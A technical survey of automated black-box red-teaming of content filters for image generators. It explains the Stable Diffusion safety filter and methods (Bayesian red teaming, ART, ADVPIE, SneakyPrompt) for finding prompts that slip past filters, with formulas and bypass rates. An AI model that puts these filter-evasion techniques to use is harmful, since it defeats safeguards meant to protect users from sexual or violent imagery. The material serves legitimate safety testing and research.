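# Automated black-box testing of content filters for images, sound and video

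## What content filters do and what an outside tester can see

Content filters are programs that block or flag harmful pictures, video, sound or text. Companies that run generators, which make an image, a clip or a voice from a written request (the prompt), put filters around them to stop users from obtaining, for example, violent or sexual images. Platforms that publish users' uploads check them for harmful material with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In automated black-box testing, a program searches for inputs on which these systems fail, using the answers to earlier inputs to choose the next ones. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only inputs and answers, not the model's weights, its code or its gradients (the derivatives that would show which way to change an input). The system under test, including any filters around it, is called the target, and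 one input together with its answer is called a query.

### Where the filters sit

A prompt filter runs before the generator starts. This saves the computation of making a picture that would be blocked, but the filter has to predict from the words what the picture would show. *DiffGuard* (2024) presents a text-based checker of this kind, and *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) presents one that compares a numerical summary of the prompt with sets of benign and harmful concepts. An output filter checks the finished picture. Some services also check inputs in combination, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a harmful edit.

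Large services combine several of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety report for an image generator, describes using a language model to check the request, then checking any image the user supplies, the image and prompt together, and the result before the user sees it. For its video and sound generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models over prompts, frames of the output video and transcripts of the audio, so those models check speech as text. The generator itself can also refuse, which leaves the tester without a picture, just as a filter's block does. Google notes that its Gemini image models may reply in words that they cannot make an unsafe image, and its interface marks such a refusal differently from a filter's block.

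An upload filter checks what users submit, without a generator in between. Developers can build one with OpenAI's moderation service, which accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. In the company's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The service does not classify audio. Several categories, including hate, cover only text, so an image sent alone scores 0 in them. Those zeros don't show that the image is clean, because the service did not check it for those categories.

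### How the Stable Diffusion filter works

Most commercial filters are closed, including the one OpenAI used for its image generator DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in 2022, came with a filter whose code anyone can read. That filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into a shared space.

CLIP does this with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from an input, in such a way that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In training, its developers fed it batches of N pictures with their captions, computed the similarity of every picture to every caption (an N × N grid), and adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower the rest. The textbook case, which *Generative Models* (2026) also uses, is a photograph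 of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat", whose embeddings come out very close together. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), measures closeness by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of two images, or of an image and a text. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

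Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the filter's design from the code, since its makers had not documented it. Stable Diffusion first makes the picture. CLIP's image encoder then turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers, $e$, and the filter computes the similarity of $e$ to 17 stored embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$. Each stored embedding came from a word or short phrase passed through CLIP's text encoder, and each has its own threshold $t_i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. The filter blocks the picture if, for any $i$,

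$$\text{sim}(e, c_i) > t_i - a$$

Here $a$ is normally 0. It rises to 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter, when the picture is close to one of three further "special care" concepts, which all represent children. When the filter blocks a query, the user gets a black image.

The release contained the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all of them concern sexual content. A picture of a bloody fight therefore passes, and adjusting the thresholds would not change that, because the filter has no concept for it. Closeness in CLIP's space is also only a rough proxy for harm, so the filter can block harmless pictures. Boykis (2022) found that it blacked out dolphins. The filter's ordinary output was a black image and a flag for unsafe content, without the 17 similarities it had computed.

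### Generator failures and filter misses

Testing a generator that has content filters can reveal generator failures, which are harmful outputs whether or not a filter would catch them, and filter misses, which are harmful content that a filter lets through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) counts the two separately. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the images, used an automated grader to judge which ones broke the rules, and then checked which of those its filters had caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

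| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt or image check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In thinking mode, the generator produced harmful images less than a third as often as in standard mode, but the filters missed three times as large a share of them. A tester would prefer thinking mode if they looked only at the generator, but standard mode if they looked only at the filters. Harmful images reached the user at almost the same rate in both modes, a little under 1% of images. OpenAI's explanation is that the thinking model turns many of the hostile requests into safe ones, which leaves fewer harmful images for the filters to catch.

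The two kinds of finding, generator failures and filter misses, need different judges. A judge is whatever classifier, model or person the tester uses to decide that an output is harmful. The filter itself can be the judge for generator failures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, searched for prompts that lead Stable Diffusion to draw unsafe images, and they used Stable Diffusion's own filter to decide which images were unsafe. This is a reasonable way to study the generator, but it can never find a filter miss, because it only counts an image as unsafe if the filter catches it.

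To find content that the filter misses, the tester needs a judge that is independent of the filter and, ideally, better than it. OpenAI's grader ran at high reasoning effort and took the consensus of ten judgements per image, which is more computation than a filter serving live traffic can easily use. Such judges still make mistakes. The job is narrower with an upload filter, because the tester already knows what the original shows, such as a cat, and only has to confirm that an altered copy still shows it.

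The bypass rate is the share of test inputs that the filter allows, whatever the output shows, while the attack success rate counts only allowed inputs whose output the judge calls harmful. In the Images 2.5 card, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models tested, answered 77.0% of the hostile prompts with a safe image and 1.09% with an unsafe one, and the other 21.9% were blocked. These figures give a bypass rate of about 78% and an attack success rate of about 1%.

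### Four levels of feedback

OpenAI could fill in its table because it had the blocked images. Outside testers don't get those images, and what they do get varies considerably between services. In its report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final label. It lists reusing inputs developed on a substitute model as a further method. These categories describe classifiers, which return at most a label and scores. A generator can also return content for the tester to examine, which adds another level of access.

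| Feedback | What comes back from a filter that blocks cats | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | "Cat: 0.83" | Whether a change brought the input nearer to being blocked |
| Verdict plus output | "Allowed" and a picture, or "blocked" and no picture | How cat-like the picture is, if there is a picture |
| Verdict or label alone | "Allowed" or "blocked" | Which side of the decision boundary the input is on |
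| No feedback | Nothing that guides the search | Only whether the finished inputs work |

The decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier flags from those it allows. In the last row, the tester prepares inputs on a surrogate, a model the tester controls, and then tries them on the target. This sometimes works because, as NIST reports, different models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries.

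How much a tester can see depends on the tester's access as well as on the filter. A developer who calls OpenAI's moderation service gets its scores, but someone who uploads a picture to a website built on that service may learn only whether the picture stayed up.

Real services don't match any one row exactly. According to Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a blocked prompt to its Imagen generator returns an error, while a blocked output is left out, so a customer who asked for four images may receive two. Customers can also request a code for the category of the block and safety scores rounded to one decimal place. Google returns scores for the prompt and the images that got through, but not for filtered images, and it never shows scores for some of its more sensitive filters. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes two statuses for its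 image generators, one for a flagged input and one for a flagged output, which is withheld. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, reproduces an error message for a request for six images. The message includes the stage of the block (output) and the category (sexual), but no image or score. Google and Black Forest Labs let customers adjust how strict the filter is, so a bypass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting used.

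In all of these services, a blocked query returns no output, so the tester's own judge has nothing to score. The judge can grade every picture that gets through, from no cat to an obvious cat, but the tester can't tell whether a blocked query came close to passing. The more queries the filter blocks, the more information the tester loses. In the sexual category of the Images 2.5 evaluation, the filters around GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst blocked 89.1% of the test prompts, so an outsider running the same prompts would have had a picture to judge for about one in nine. A target that returns graded scores for blocked inputs does not have this problem.

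### The search loop

Nearly all automated testers run some version of the same loop: propose, query, score, update. Suppose an image service has a filter meant to block pictures of cats, and a tester wants to find cat pictures that get through. The tester has a list of several thousand everyday prompts, a separate cat detector to act as judge, and a query budget (the maximum number of queries it can make) of 500.

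The program sends twenty randomly chosen prompts. The filter blocks "A tabby asleep on a windowsill". "A lighthouse at dusk" returns a picture that the judge scores at 0.01. "A witch's kitchen" returns one that scores 0.4, because something like a tail is sticking out from behind the stove. The program then raises its estimate for prompts close in meaning to the kitchen prompt, as measured by the distance between embeddings, lowers it for prompts near the lighthouse prompt, and uses the new estimates to pick the next twenty. After a few rounds, the filter may allow a farmhouse scene with a whole cat on the rug. The program continues until it has used all 500 queries.

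The filter may have blocked the tabby prompt because of the word "tabby", before the service made any picture, or it may have detected a perfect cat in the finished image. The program has to enter a zero, a guess or nothing for this query, and the service's answer doesn't show which is right. If the service had returned a cat score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.30, the score would have shown that a small change might be enough to get past the filter.

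The loop has the same structure with other kinds of feedback, but its parts change. When a classifier returns only a label, the candidate is often a single picture that the program alters in small steps, and the score is the size of the alteration needed to change the label. When the target gives no feedback, the program runs the whole loop on the surrogate and sends only the final result to the target. The update can also change something other than a list of estimates, such as the weights of a language model that writes the prompts.

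Testers automate the loop mainly because failures are rare. At the 1.09% rate in the Images 2.5 card, a person trying prompts one at a time would see an unsafe image about once in 92 tries, even with prompts that OpenAI designed to cause trouble. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier methods for sending every test case without learning from previous answers, which takes a prohibitive number of queries when each one costs money. Google and Black Forest Labs don't charge for blocked images, but blocked queries can have other consequences. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, so a long run of blocked queries could end a test early. Automation also lets testers repeat the same search after a filter changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the scores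 may need recalibrating.

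## Bayesian search for ordinary prompts that produce harmful images

Bayesian optimisation searches for high values of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. A program fits a statistical model to its results so far and uses it to predict a value, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untried candidate. It uses these predictions to choose the most promising candidate, evaluates it, and refits the model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues adapted this to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. In their method, Bayesian red teaming, each evaluation queries a generator, and the function is a graded score for how harmful the output is. Most of their tests were on chatbots, but one was on Stable Diffusion.

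### The prompts and the score

For the image test, Lee and colleagues generated a large pool of everyday prompts by having a language model, OPT-66B, continue nine requests for lists of image prompts. The requests differed in their opening words ("Image of", "Photo of" or "Picture of") and their subject (various images, real-world objects or human-related images), and none asked for anything harmful. The pool held 79,072 different prompts, about sixteen times the query budget of 5,000.

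The score came from Stable Diffusion's own filter, which compares the embedding $e$ of a finished picture with stored concepts $c_i$, each with a threshold $t_i$. With $a$ as the small adjustment for pictures close to the "special care" concepts, the score of a prompt $u$ is

$$f(u) = \max_i\big(\text{sim}(e, c_i) - t_i\big) + a$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is above 0 exactly when the filter would block the picture. If a concept has a threshold of 0.20, a picture with a similarity of 0.25 gets 0.05 before rescaling, and a picture with a similarity of 0.19 gets −0.01. The ordinary filter would simply allow the second picture, but the graded score shows that it came close to a block. The wording of the prompt plays no part in the score.

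### Predicting the score of an untried prompt

The program first converts each prompt into an embedding with a sentence encoder. Its statistical model is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all the prompts as draws from one joint normal distribution. Two scores are strongly correlated if the prompts' embeddings are close and almost independent if they are far apart. Suppose the program has tried $n$ prompts and collected their scores in a list $y$. The model then predicts the score of an untried prompt $u$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

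$$m(u) = \mu + k^{\top} K^{-1}(y - \mu), \qquad s^2(u) = \sigma^2 - k^{\top} K^{-1} k$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the model's mean and variance before it has any scores near $u$. $K$ is the table of covariances among the tried prompts, and $k$ lists the covariances between $u$ and each of them. The predicted mean moves towards the scores of similar prompts, and the predicted variance shrinks as the program tries more prompts near $u$.

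Suppose $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.6$, and the only prompt tried so far scored 0.3. An untried prompt with a correlation of 0.9 to it gets a mean of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(1 − 0.81) = 0.26. An untried prompt with a correlation of 0.1 gets a mean of 0.03, and its standard deviation stays at about 0.60 because the one result gives almost no information about it.

Inverting $K$ takes time that grows with the cube of the number of tried prompts. The program therefore fits the model to at most 1,000 of them, which it picks to be as far apart as possible.

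### Choosing the next query

If the program always queried the prompt with the highest mean, it would tend to stay near its first successes and leave most of the pool unexplored. Lee and colleagues instead rank prompts by expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt's score would exceed a reference value $r$, counting any shortfall as zero. For a normal distribution this has a closed form:

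$$\text{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(u) - r,\, 0)\big] = (m - r)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m - r}{s}$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability and $\varphi$ is its density.

Suppose the reference value is 0, there is no diversity penalty, and two prompts are untried. The first has a mean of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.2, so $z$ = 0.5 and the expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.691 + 0.2 × 0.352 = 0.14. The second has a mean of −0.1 and a deviation of 0.6, so $z$ = −0.17 and the expected improvement is −0.1 × 0.434 + 0.6 × 0.393 = 0.19. The program queries the second prompt before the first because its score could turn out much higher, even though it is less likely to produce a picture the filter would block (43% against 69%).

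Bayesian optimisation usually sets $r$ to the best score found so far, because the aim is a single best candidate. That would be a poor choice for a tester who wants many different failures. If $r$ were 0.8, the first prompt's expected improvement would fall to about 0.00001, and the program would ignore a prompt that has a 69% chance of success. The program therefore caps every past score at 0 before taking the maximum, so one very harmful picture does not raise $r$ for the other prompts. Expected improvement still differs slightly from the final tally, because it rewards high scores while the tally counts scores of 0.01 and 0.8 as one success each.

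The search starts with 50 random prompts and continues in batches of ten. To avoid near-copies within a batch, the program takes the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement and picks ten whose predicted scores depend on each other as little as possible.

### Keeping the successes varied

A search that only maximises harm could use its whole budget on rewordings of one successful prompt. Lee and colleagues measure this repetition with Self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU computes each text's BLEU score against the others in the set and averages the results, so a lower number means more variety. "A cat on a rug" shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with "a cat on a chair", which gives a BLEU score of about 77 out of 100. "A kitten upon the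 carpet" shares only the word "a" with either, although it describes nearly the same picture as the first. Self-BLEU therefore measures variety of wording, which may differ from variety of pictures.

The program subtracts a multiple of this measure from the score:

$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda \, g(u)$$

where $g(u)$ is the Self-BLEU of the successful prompts with $u$ added. The program can compute $g$ without querying the target, so the penalty lowers a prompt's mean and leaves its deviation unchanged. In the example above, suppose the second prompt repeats phrases from earlier successes and loses 0.2, while the first loses nothing and the reference value stays at 0. The second prompt's expected improvement falls to 0.12, and the first prompt now goes ahead of it. The program also adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs. In the image test it raised $\lambda$ by 1% whenever the Self-BLEU of the successes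 was above 53 and lowered it when the figure fell below 52.

### Editing the prompts

A fixed pool limits what the search can find, so the second version of the method can also replace up to three words in a prompt. For each word, a language model that predicts missing words suggests up to 40 substitutes, and the program keeps those that are the same part of speech. A ten-word prompt could have more than seven million versions with three changed words, too many to examine one by one. The program instead makes the best single replacement, then the best second one, then the best third, comparing about 1,200 versions in total. These comparisons require no queries because a Gaussian process supplies the scores.

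This version needs two Gaussian processes. The first predicts how high a prompt from the pool could score after the best edits, and the program uses it to choose which prompt to edit. The second predicts the score of a particular edited text, and the program uses it to choose the words. A prompt that scores low unedited may still be a good starting point if a small change would raise its score a lot.

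### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Lee and colleagues gave each method 5,000 queries and averaged the results over three runs. They also tested two earlier methods in which a language model writes new prompts. One shows the model examples from the pool, mostly high-scoring ones, and the other fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on successful prompts.

| Method | Share of queries with a harmful picture | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Extra queries to score the pool |
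|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 5.53% | 53.1 | None |
| Bayesian selection | 27.59% | 52.4 | None |
| Bayesian selection with edits | 71.34% | 52.5 | None |
| Language model shown examples | 6.52% | 55.2 | 79,072 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 47.87% | 71.1 | 79,072 |

Bayesian selection without edits found about five times as many harmful pictures as random choice. If 5.53% of the whole pool produces such pictures, the pool contains about 4,400 successful prompts. Bayesian selection found nearly 1,400 of them, almost a third, after trying 6% of the pool. The version that also edits prompts could try ones outside the pool, and it found about 3,600 successful prompts.

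The fine-tuned language model had a higher success rate than plain selection, but its prompts were much more repetitive. It also needed scores for the entire pool before it could start, so it used about 84,000 queries in total. On a service that charges for each picture, the extra queries could matter more than the higher success rate.

These results date from 2023, and the model is older. There is little sign that open models have become less likely to produce harmful images since then. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on the same set of prompts, 90% of them adversarial. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. They note that better drawing ability could explain some of the rise, since a more realistic picture of something harmful is more likely to count as harmful. The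 study did not cover commercial services with several layers of filters.

It is also unclear how ordinary the successful prompts were. The pool was innocuous in origin, but the score did not depend on the prompt's wording, and the editing step in the image test could insert explicit words. One chatbot experiment suggests how much this could matter. When Lee and colleagues allowed only inputs that a classifier rated inoffensive, the success rate of the strongest editing version on one pool fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, still well above the fine-tuned language model's 5.4% under the same rule.

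### The filter as its own judge

When the test used Stable Diffusion's own filter to judge images, it could find generator failures but no filter misses. If the generator produced a harmful image and the filter scored it below 0, the program recorded an unsuccessful query and lowered its estimates for similar prompts, which moved the search away from prompts where the filter would miss harmful images.

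The judge's gaps and mistakes also affected the results. Violent scenes counted as safe, and harmless pictures that the filter wrongly blocked counted as successes. Lee and colleagues had people check a sample of the chatbot results, but not the images.

A tester with an independent judge could use the same search to look for filter misses, counting only pictures that the filter allows. The graded score is harder to obtain on a closed service. Lee and colleagues could compute it even for pictures that the filter would block. Some forms of Bayesian search need only labels, but this one relies on each picture's distance from the threshold.

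### Requiring the prompt to look harmless

Later work counted a test as successful only if the prompt itself was harmless. Such prompts matter because a prompt filter has little to detect in them, and a user with no bad intentions might type them. A harmless prompt can lead to a harmful image if, for example, the model fills in a vague description with something harmful from its training data, or draws what the prompt says to leave out, as when "a room with no cat" produces a cat.

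People can find such prompts by hand. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge to collect them, whose first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and images. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used four language models to expand 1,000 of the human prompts into 27,650 new ones, following seven strategies they had identified in the contributors' notes. They sent every prompt to five generators, without using earlier results to choose later prompts. Three classifiers rated 31%, 36% and 12% of the images unsafe, on average.

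They measured variety by the number of different places the prompts mention, which rose from 58 to 535. Some of that increase is expected, because the new set is about 28 times larger and one of the seven strategies swaps place names.

### ART: two models in place of the pool

*ART* (2024) presents an automatic system, also called ART, that searches for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. A language model, the Writer, produces each prompt instead of drawing it from a fixed pool. The search starts from "a pic of a cat", a category of harm and some keywords. The Writer rewrites the prompt to suit the category, and the target draws it. A second model that can read images, the Guide, then takes the picture and the prompt together and writes instructions for bringing the picture closer to the category. The Writer revises the prompt accordingly, and the process repeats for 50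 rounds.

Both models needed special training, so ART's developers searched a public gallery of prompts and pictures for 81 keywords. They kept a prompt only if three text classifiers all rated it safe and at least one of three image classifiers flagged a picture made from it. This left 8,183 different prompts in seven categories, from which the Writer and the Guide learned what kinds of safe wording go with unsafe pictures.

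This method relies less on the target's answers than Bayesian red teaming does. The Guide receives only the latest picture and prompt, and neither model keeps a record of earlier rounds. The judges score the prompts and pictures only after the last round, so the search needs pictures from the target but no graded score. Most of the system's information about harmful results comes from its training data, and the system can move to a new target without retraining.

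ART used four judges for prompts and six for images. A prompt succeeded if no prompt judge flagged it and at least one image judge flagged at least one of five pictures made from it, so each prompt had thirty chances to trigger an image flag. With filters switched off, the success rates were 56.25% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% on version 2.1 and 63.31% on the larger XL version.

As a baseline, ordinary photo captions succeeded 6.27% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 under this generous rule. In models that Friedrich and colleagues trained themselves, about 1% of the pictures from safe prompts were classified as unsafe, which they attributed to classifier noise. At that rate, about 5% of prompts would have at least one of five pictures flagged, so most of the 6.27% could also be noise. That much noise can't explain a rate of 56.25%.

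Stable Diffusion's filter was one of the six image judges, so the results in *ART* also show what that filter misses. On version 1.5, the prompts that passed the prompt judges produced 7,815 pictures across the seven categories. The filter flagged 189 of them, while Q16, a more general detector of inappropriate images, flagged 1,616. At least 1,427 pictures triggered Q16 but not the filter. Some of these are surely false alarms, but Q16 flagged only 12 of the 1,240 pictures made from ordinary captions. If the filter's score had guided the search, as it did in Lee and colleagues' test, the program would have treated these pictures as safe.

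ART's developers also compared its prompts with a sample of human-written ones from the public challenge, using a newer image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Among prompts that the judges rated safe, 61% of the human-written ones produced harmful images, against 65% to 84% of ART's, depending on the category. For the commercial services DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, the developers show examples of harmful images that got past the filters but give no success rates.

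### ADVPIE: steering the choice of words

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes ADVPIE, a system that requires no training. Instead of the pool, it starts with 330 harmless prompts, 30 for each of eleven categories of harm. An off-the-shelf model revises each prompt over 20 rounds, with three pictures per round. Another off-the-shelf model, Gemma 3, scores both the prompt and the picture from −1 to 1, with explanations. The revising model also receives a list of the most successful prompts so far and a comparison of the last two attempts.

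ADVPIE combines the two grades into one number:

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{picture grade} - 0.2 \times \text{prompt grade}$$

A harmless prompt (graded −0.8) with a picture graded 0.5 scores 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56. An openly harmful prompt (graded 0.9) scores lower, at 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38, even though its picture is more harmful (graded 0.7).

The program then credits this score to every token in the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word) and keeps a running average for each token, $\bar{s}$. A language model picks each next token according to a list of numbers called logits, where a higher logit means a higher probability. ADVPIE shifts the logit $\ell$ of each token:

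$$\ell' = \ell + 0.5\,\bar{s}\,\sigma_\ell \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\,n}$$

$\sigma_\ell$ is the spread of the logits at that step, and $n$ is the number of times the token has come up. The last factor applies only to tokens with a positive average, so the bonus for a successful word shrinks with use, but the penalty for an unsuccessful one does not. With a spread of 2, a new token with an average of 0.6 has its logit raised by 0.6, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at a sampling temperature of 1. After four uses, the increase is 0.2, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

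This method still seems to help, though it is much cruder than a Gaussian process because every word in a successful prompt gets the same credit, even "the". On one category and one target, the success rate fell from 37.67% to 24.50% when Ma and colleagues removed the adjustment of the logits. It fell further, to 21.83%, when they removed the score-based guidance, which includes the list of earlier successes. That was worse than the 27.33% they got without any structured feedback.

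On the open models, an attempt counted as a success only if OpenAI's moderation service accepted the prompt and a judge flagged at least one of the three pictures. Ma and colleagues report separate rates for three automatic judges: Gemma 3, LLaVA Guard (an open safety classifier) and Google's SafeSearch. They also had three people rate 220 prompt-picture pairs for each open model. The last column shows how often a majority of the raters found the prompt harmless and the picture harmful.

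| Target | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% | 11.5% |
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% | 11.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's commercial service | 50.45% | 38.00% | 1.15% | Not tested |

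Gemma 3 guided the search as well as judging its results, so its column is the least convincing. SafeSearch covers few kinds of harm, mainly adult content and violence, which explains at least part of its low figures. The human figures are not directly comparable with the automatic ones, because people rated single pictures while the automatic judges had three chances per prompt. Even so, this difference does not easily explain the gap between 11% and 58.71% on FLUX.1-schnell. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the rates, because Ma and colleagues ran ART under the same conditions and ADVPIE beat it on all five targets according to LLaVA Guard, which had no part in the search.

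The commercial service is the only target in the table that had its own filters switched on, so a harmful picture from it was a filter miss, which the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test could not have found. But for this target Ma and colleagues counted a prompt as safe whenever the service accepted it, with no separate check on the wording. Some of the prompts they publish openly describe blood and injury after two or three revisions. At least some of the successes on this service therefore show that its prompt filter lets explicit requests through, and provide little evidence about harmless ones.

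When the service rejects a prompt, ADVPIE treats the rejection as a sign that the wording was too explicit and lowers the scores of the prompt's tokens. That is reasonable if a prompt filter caused the rejection. But if the service generated a harmful image and then withheld it, the same rule would steer the search away from the words that led the generator to produce it.

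## Reinforcement learning against the filter of DALL-E 2

Unlike ART and ADVPIE, which start from harmless prompts, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) starts from prompts that a filter has already blocked and searches for another wording that would get the same picture through. The system, also called SneakyPrompt, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a number (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several different filters, and on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with its own closed filter. After each attempt, the program received the filter's verdict and, if the verdict was "allowed", a picture.

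### From a blocked prompt to a new one

In some tests, Yang and colleagues used a filter that blocks pictures of cats and dogs, which let them show results without harmful content. Suppose this filter has blocked the prompt "The cat is curled on the cushion near a sunny window". The program needs to find, in as few queries as possible, a rewording that passes the filter and still produces a picture matching the original sentence.

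The program first checks the prompt for words to replace, using a list of sensitive terms. If it finds none, it deletes each word in turn, measures how much this lowers a text classifier's estimate that the prompt is harmful, and picks the word with the largest effect. In the example, that word is "cat". The program replaces it with three tokens and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It draws them from the 29,127 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 that have at most ten characters. A single word still has 29,127³ possible replacements, or about 25 trillion, most of them gibberish.

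A small neural network, called the policy network, chooses the tokens. It assigns every token a probability of coming first and draws one, then assigns every token a probability of coming second given the first, and so on. The probability of a whole replacement $C$ is the product of the three:

$$P(C) = P(c_1)\,P(c_2 \mid c_1)\,P(c_3 \mid c_1, c_2)$$

The program sends the reworded prompt to the target, turns the response into a reward, and updates the network. After five blocks in a row, it also starts replacing another word. It stops when an allowed picture has a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26 to the original sentence. It also stops after 60 queries, when the rewards no longer change, or when it has replaced 30% of the prompt's tokens, and in those cases it returns the best allowed prompt so far. The network restarts from random weights for each new prompt.

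Yang and colleagues explain the idea geometrically. The filter's decision boundary cuts through the region of embedding space that holds prompts with similar meanings, and the program searches that region for a point on the allowed side.

### The reward

For query number $q$ out of a budget of $Q$, the reward is

$$r_q = \begin{cases} \text{sim}(\text{picture},\ \text{original prompt}) & \text{if the filter allows the query} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks it} \end{cases}$$

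The program compares the new picture with the original words because it has no original picture, which the filter withheld. With $Q$ = 60, a short search against the cat filter might go like this (the similarities are invented):

| Query | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | −1/600 = −0.002 |
| 2 | Allowed: a sunlit cushion, no cat | 0.19 |
| 3 | Blocked | −3/600 = −0.005 |
| 4 | Allowed: a cat on a cushion | 0.28, so the search stops |

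After each query the program takes one step of gradient descent on the loss

$$\text{loss} = -r_q \ln P(C)$$

A positive reward makes the tokens the agent has just used more likely, and a negative reward makes them less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the size of the reward. A block at query 30 gives a reward of −30/600 = −0.05, so an allowed picture that scores 0.25 produces an update five times as large in the opposite direction.

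The penalty for a block depends only on when the block happens. Suppose the program could send either of two prompts at query 30, one producing a faint, half-hidden cat that only just triggers the filter and the other a perfect portrait of a cat. Both would receive −0.05, although the first needs only a small change to get through. At query 10, the portrait would have received −0.017. A block therefore trains the network to avoid the tokens it has just tried, but gives it no information about how close the prompt came to passing.

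Nearly all the guidance has to come from the allowed pictures, and every allowed picture with a similarity above zero receives a positive reward. The empty cushion at query 2 therefore makes the tokens used in that query more likely, though less so than a real success would. CLIP also compares the picture with the whole sentence, so a picture can gain similarity from the cushion and the window while the cat, which the filter is meant to block, stays indistinct.

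### Results on Stable Diffusion

Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 200 harmful prompts and 100 prompts about cats and dogs. The table gives the results for six filters on Stable Diffusion and for DALL-E 2. The parameter counts come from Yang and colleagues.

| Filter | Parameters | Original prompts blocked | Bypass rate, new search | Average queries | Bypass rate, reused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
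| Word list (checks the prompt) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier (checks the prompt) | 67.0 million | 94% | 78.84% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 0 | 63% | 100% | 9.5 | 69.35% |
| Image classifier | 2.3 million | 75% | 100% | 17.2 | 71.52% |
| Image classifier using CLIP embeddings | 0.2 million | 82% | 100% | 22.3 | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 2.2 million | 81% | 99.43% | 17.3 | 59.25% |
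| DALL-E 2's filter | Unknown | 100% | 57.15% | 24.5 | 100% |

Stable Diffusion's own filter let through 37% of the unaltered harmful prompts. Rando and colleagues found that the filter ignores violence, which probably explains at least part of this result.

Yang and colleagues compared their method on this filter with three simpler searches over replacement tokens. Brute force draws the tokens at random. Greedy search draws the first at random and then adds whichever token brings the text closest to the original in embedding space. Beam search does the same with three candidates at a time. They also ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, three older methods for making text classifiers give wrong answers by swapping or misspelling words.

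| Method | Average queries | Bypass rate, new search | Bypass rate, reused prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 9.5 | 100% | 69.35% |
| TextFooler | 27.6 | 99.20% | 29.01% |
| TextBugger | 41.5 | 100% | 38.65% |
| BAE | 43.3 | 93.57% | 26.85% |
| Greedy search | 189.4 | 78.21% | 37.14% |
| Beam search | 405.3 | 87.42% | 46.31% |
| Brute force | 1,094.1 | 100% | 61.35% |

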